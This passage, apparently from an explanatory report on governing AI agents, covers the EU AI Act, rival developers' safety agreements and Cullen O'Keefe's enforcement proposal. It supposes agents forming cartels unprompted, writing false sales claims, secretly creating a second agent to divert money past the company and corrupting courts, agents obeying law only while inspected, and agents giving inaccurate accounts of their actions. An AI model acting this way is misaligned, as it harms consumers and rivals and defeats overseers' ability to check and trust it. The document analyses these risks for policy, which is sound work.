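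| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | No manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm | Yes, above that level of harm |
| General law on fraud, advertising, price-fixing and computer crime | The same conduct that it asks of any business | Often, through the company that uses or builds the agent |

A published framework gives courts, journalists and employees a standard to hold a company to. It can also encourage vague promises, because those are harder to break.

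The EU's ban comes closest to the restriction on influencing people's minds, but it depends on terms such as "manipulative" that Franklin and colleagues found hard to define. It also would not cover a message that does each patient only a little harm. General law covers some of the agents' other tricks. For example, a false claim that a price ends tonight can break advertising law whether a salesman or an agent writes it. It is less clear how courts will treat a cartel that agents form without anyone telling them to. None of these laws requires a developer to remove an agent's incentive to do such things.

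### Agreements between rivals

Developers could also agree to keep the same restrictions, so that none of them loses by being careful. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed common safety standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to InfoCom, they argued that common standards would spare more careful companies a competitive disadvantage. A company that already takes precautions gains when its rivals have to take them too, so self-interest could help sustain such an agreement.

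Each side would still have to verify that the other was complying. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

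The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe points out that the agents themselves can make such an agreement less credible. In his example, two companies consider sharing the profits from very advanced AI if both adopt minimum safety measures. Companies can act only through their agents, many of which will in future be AI systems. An agent that maximises the value of its company's shares and is willing to break the law could create a second agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the company, so the other company could hardly recover it in court. The first agent might also corrupt the court. Knowing this, the other company would probably refuse the deal.

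With a 5% chance of an incident, each of the two developers in the previous section expects $20 million if both keep the restriction, but a developer that relaxes it alone expects $22 million. Suppose they sign a contract under which a developer that cheats has to pay $10 million. If courts always collect the money, cheating brings only $12 million, so both keep the restriction. If the cheating developer's agents can hide its assets so well that courts collect only one time in ten, the expected penalty falls to $1 million. Cheating then brings an expected $21 million, and the contract no longer deters it. The chance of collecting has to be above 20% for the contract to work.

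O'Keefe proposes that both companies promise that all their advanced agents will follow the law and treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, would check the agents and how the companies built them. Neither side could use AI to its advantage in a legal dispute unless the other had equal access to the same technology. An incentive-following agent would suit this arrangement because it takes laws and penalties as given. The restriction would then give a company a benefit not counted in the earlier calculations, because its rivals would have reason to believe its promises.

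O'Keefe thinks such an agreement would probably not be watertight, and he sets aside whether competition law would allow it. The inspector would also have to distinguish an agent that follows the law from one that obeys it only while being checked. The agent's own account of its actions may not help much, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.
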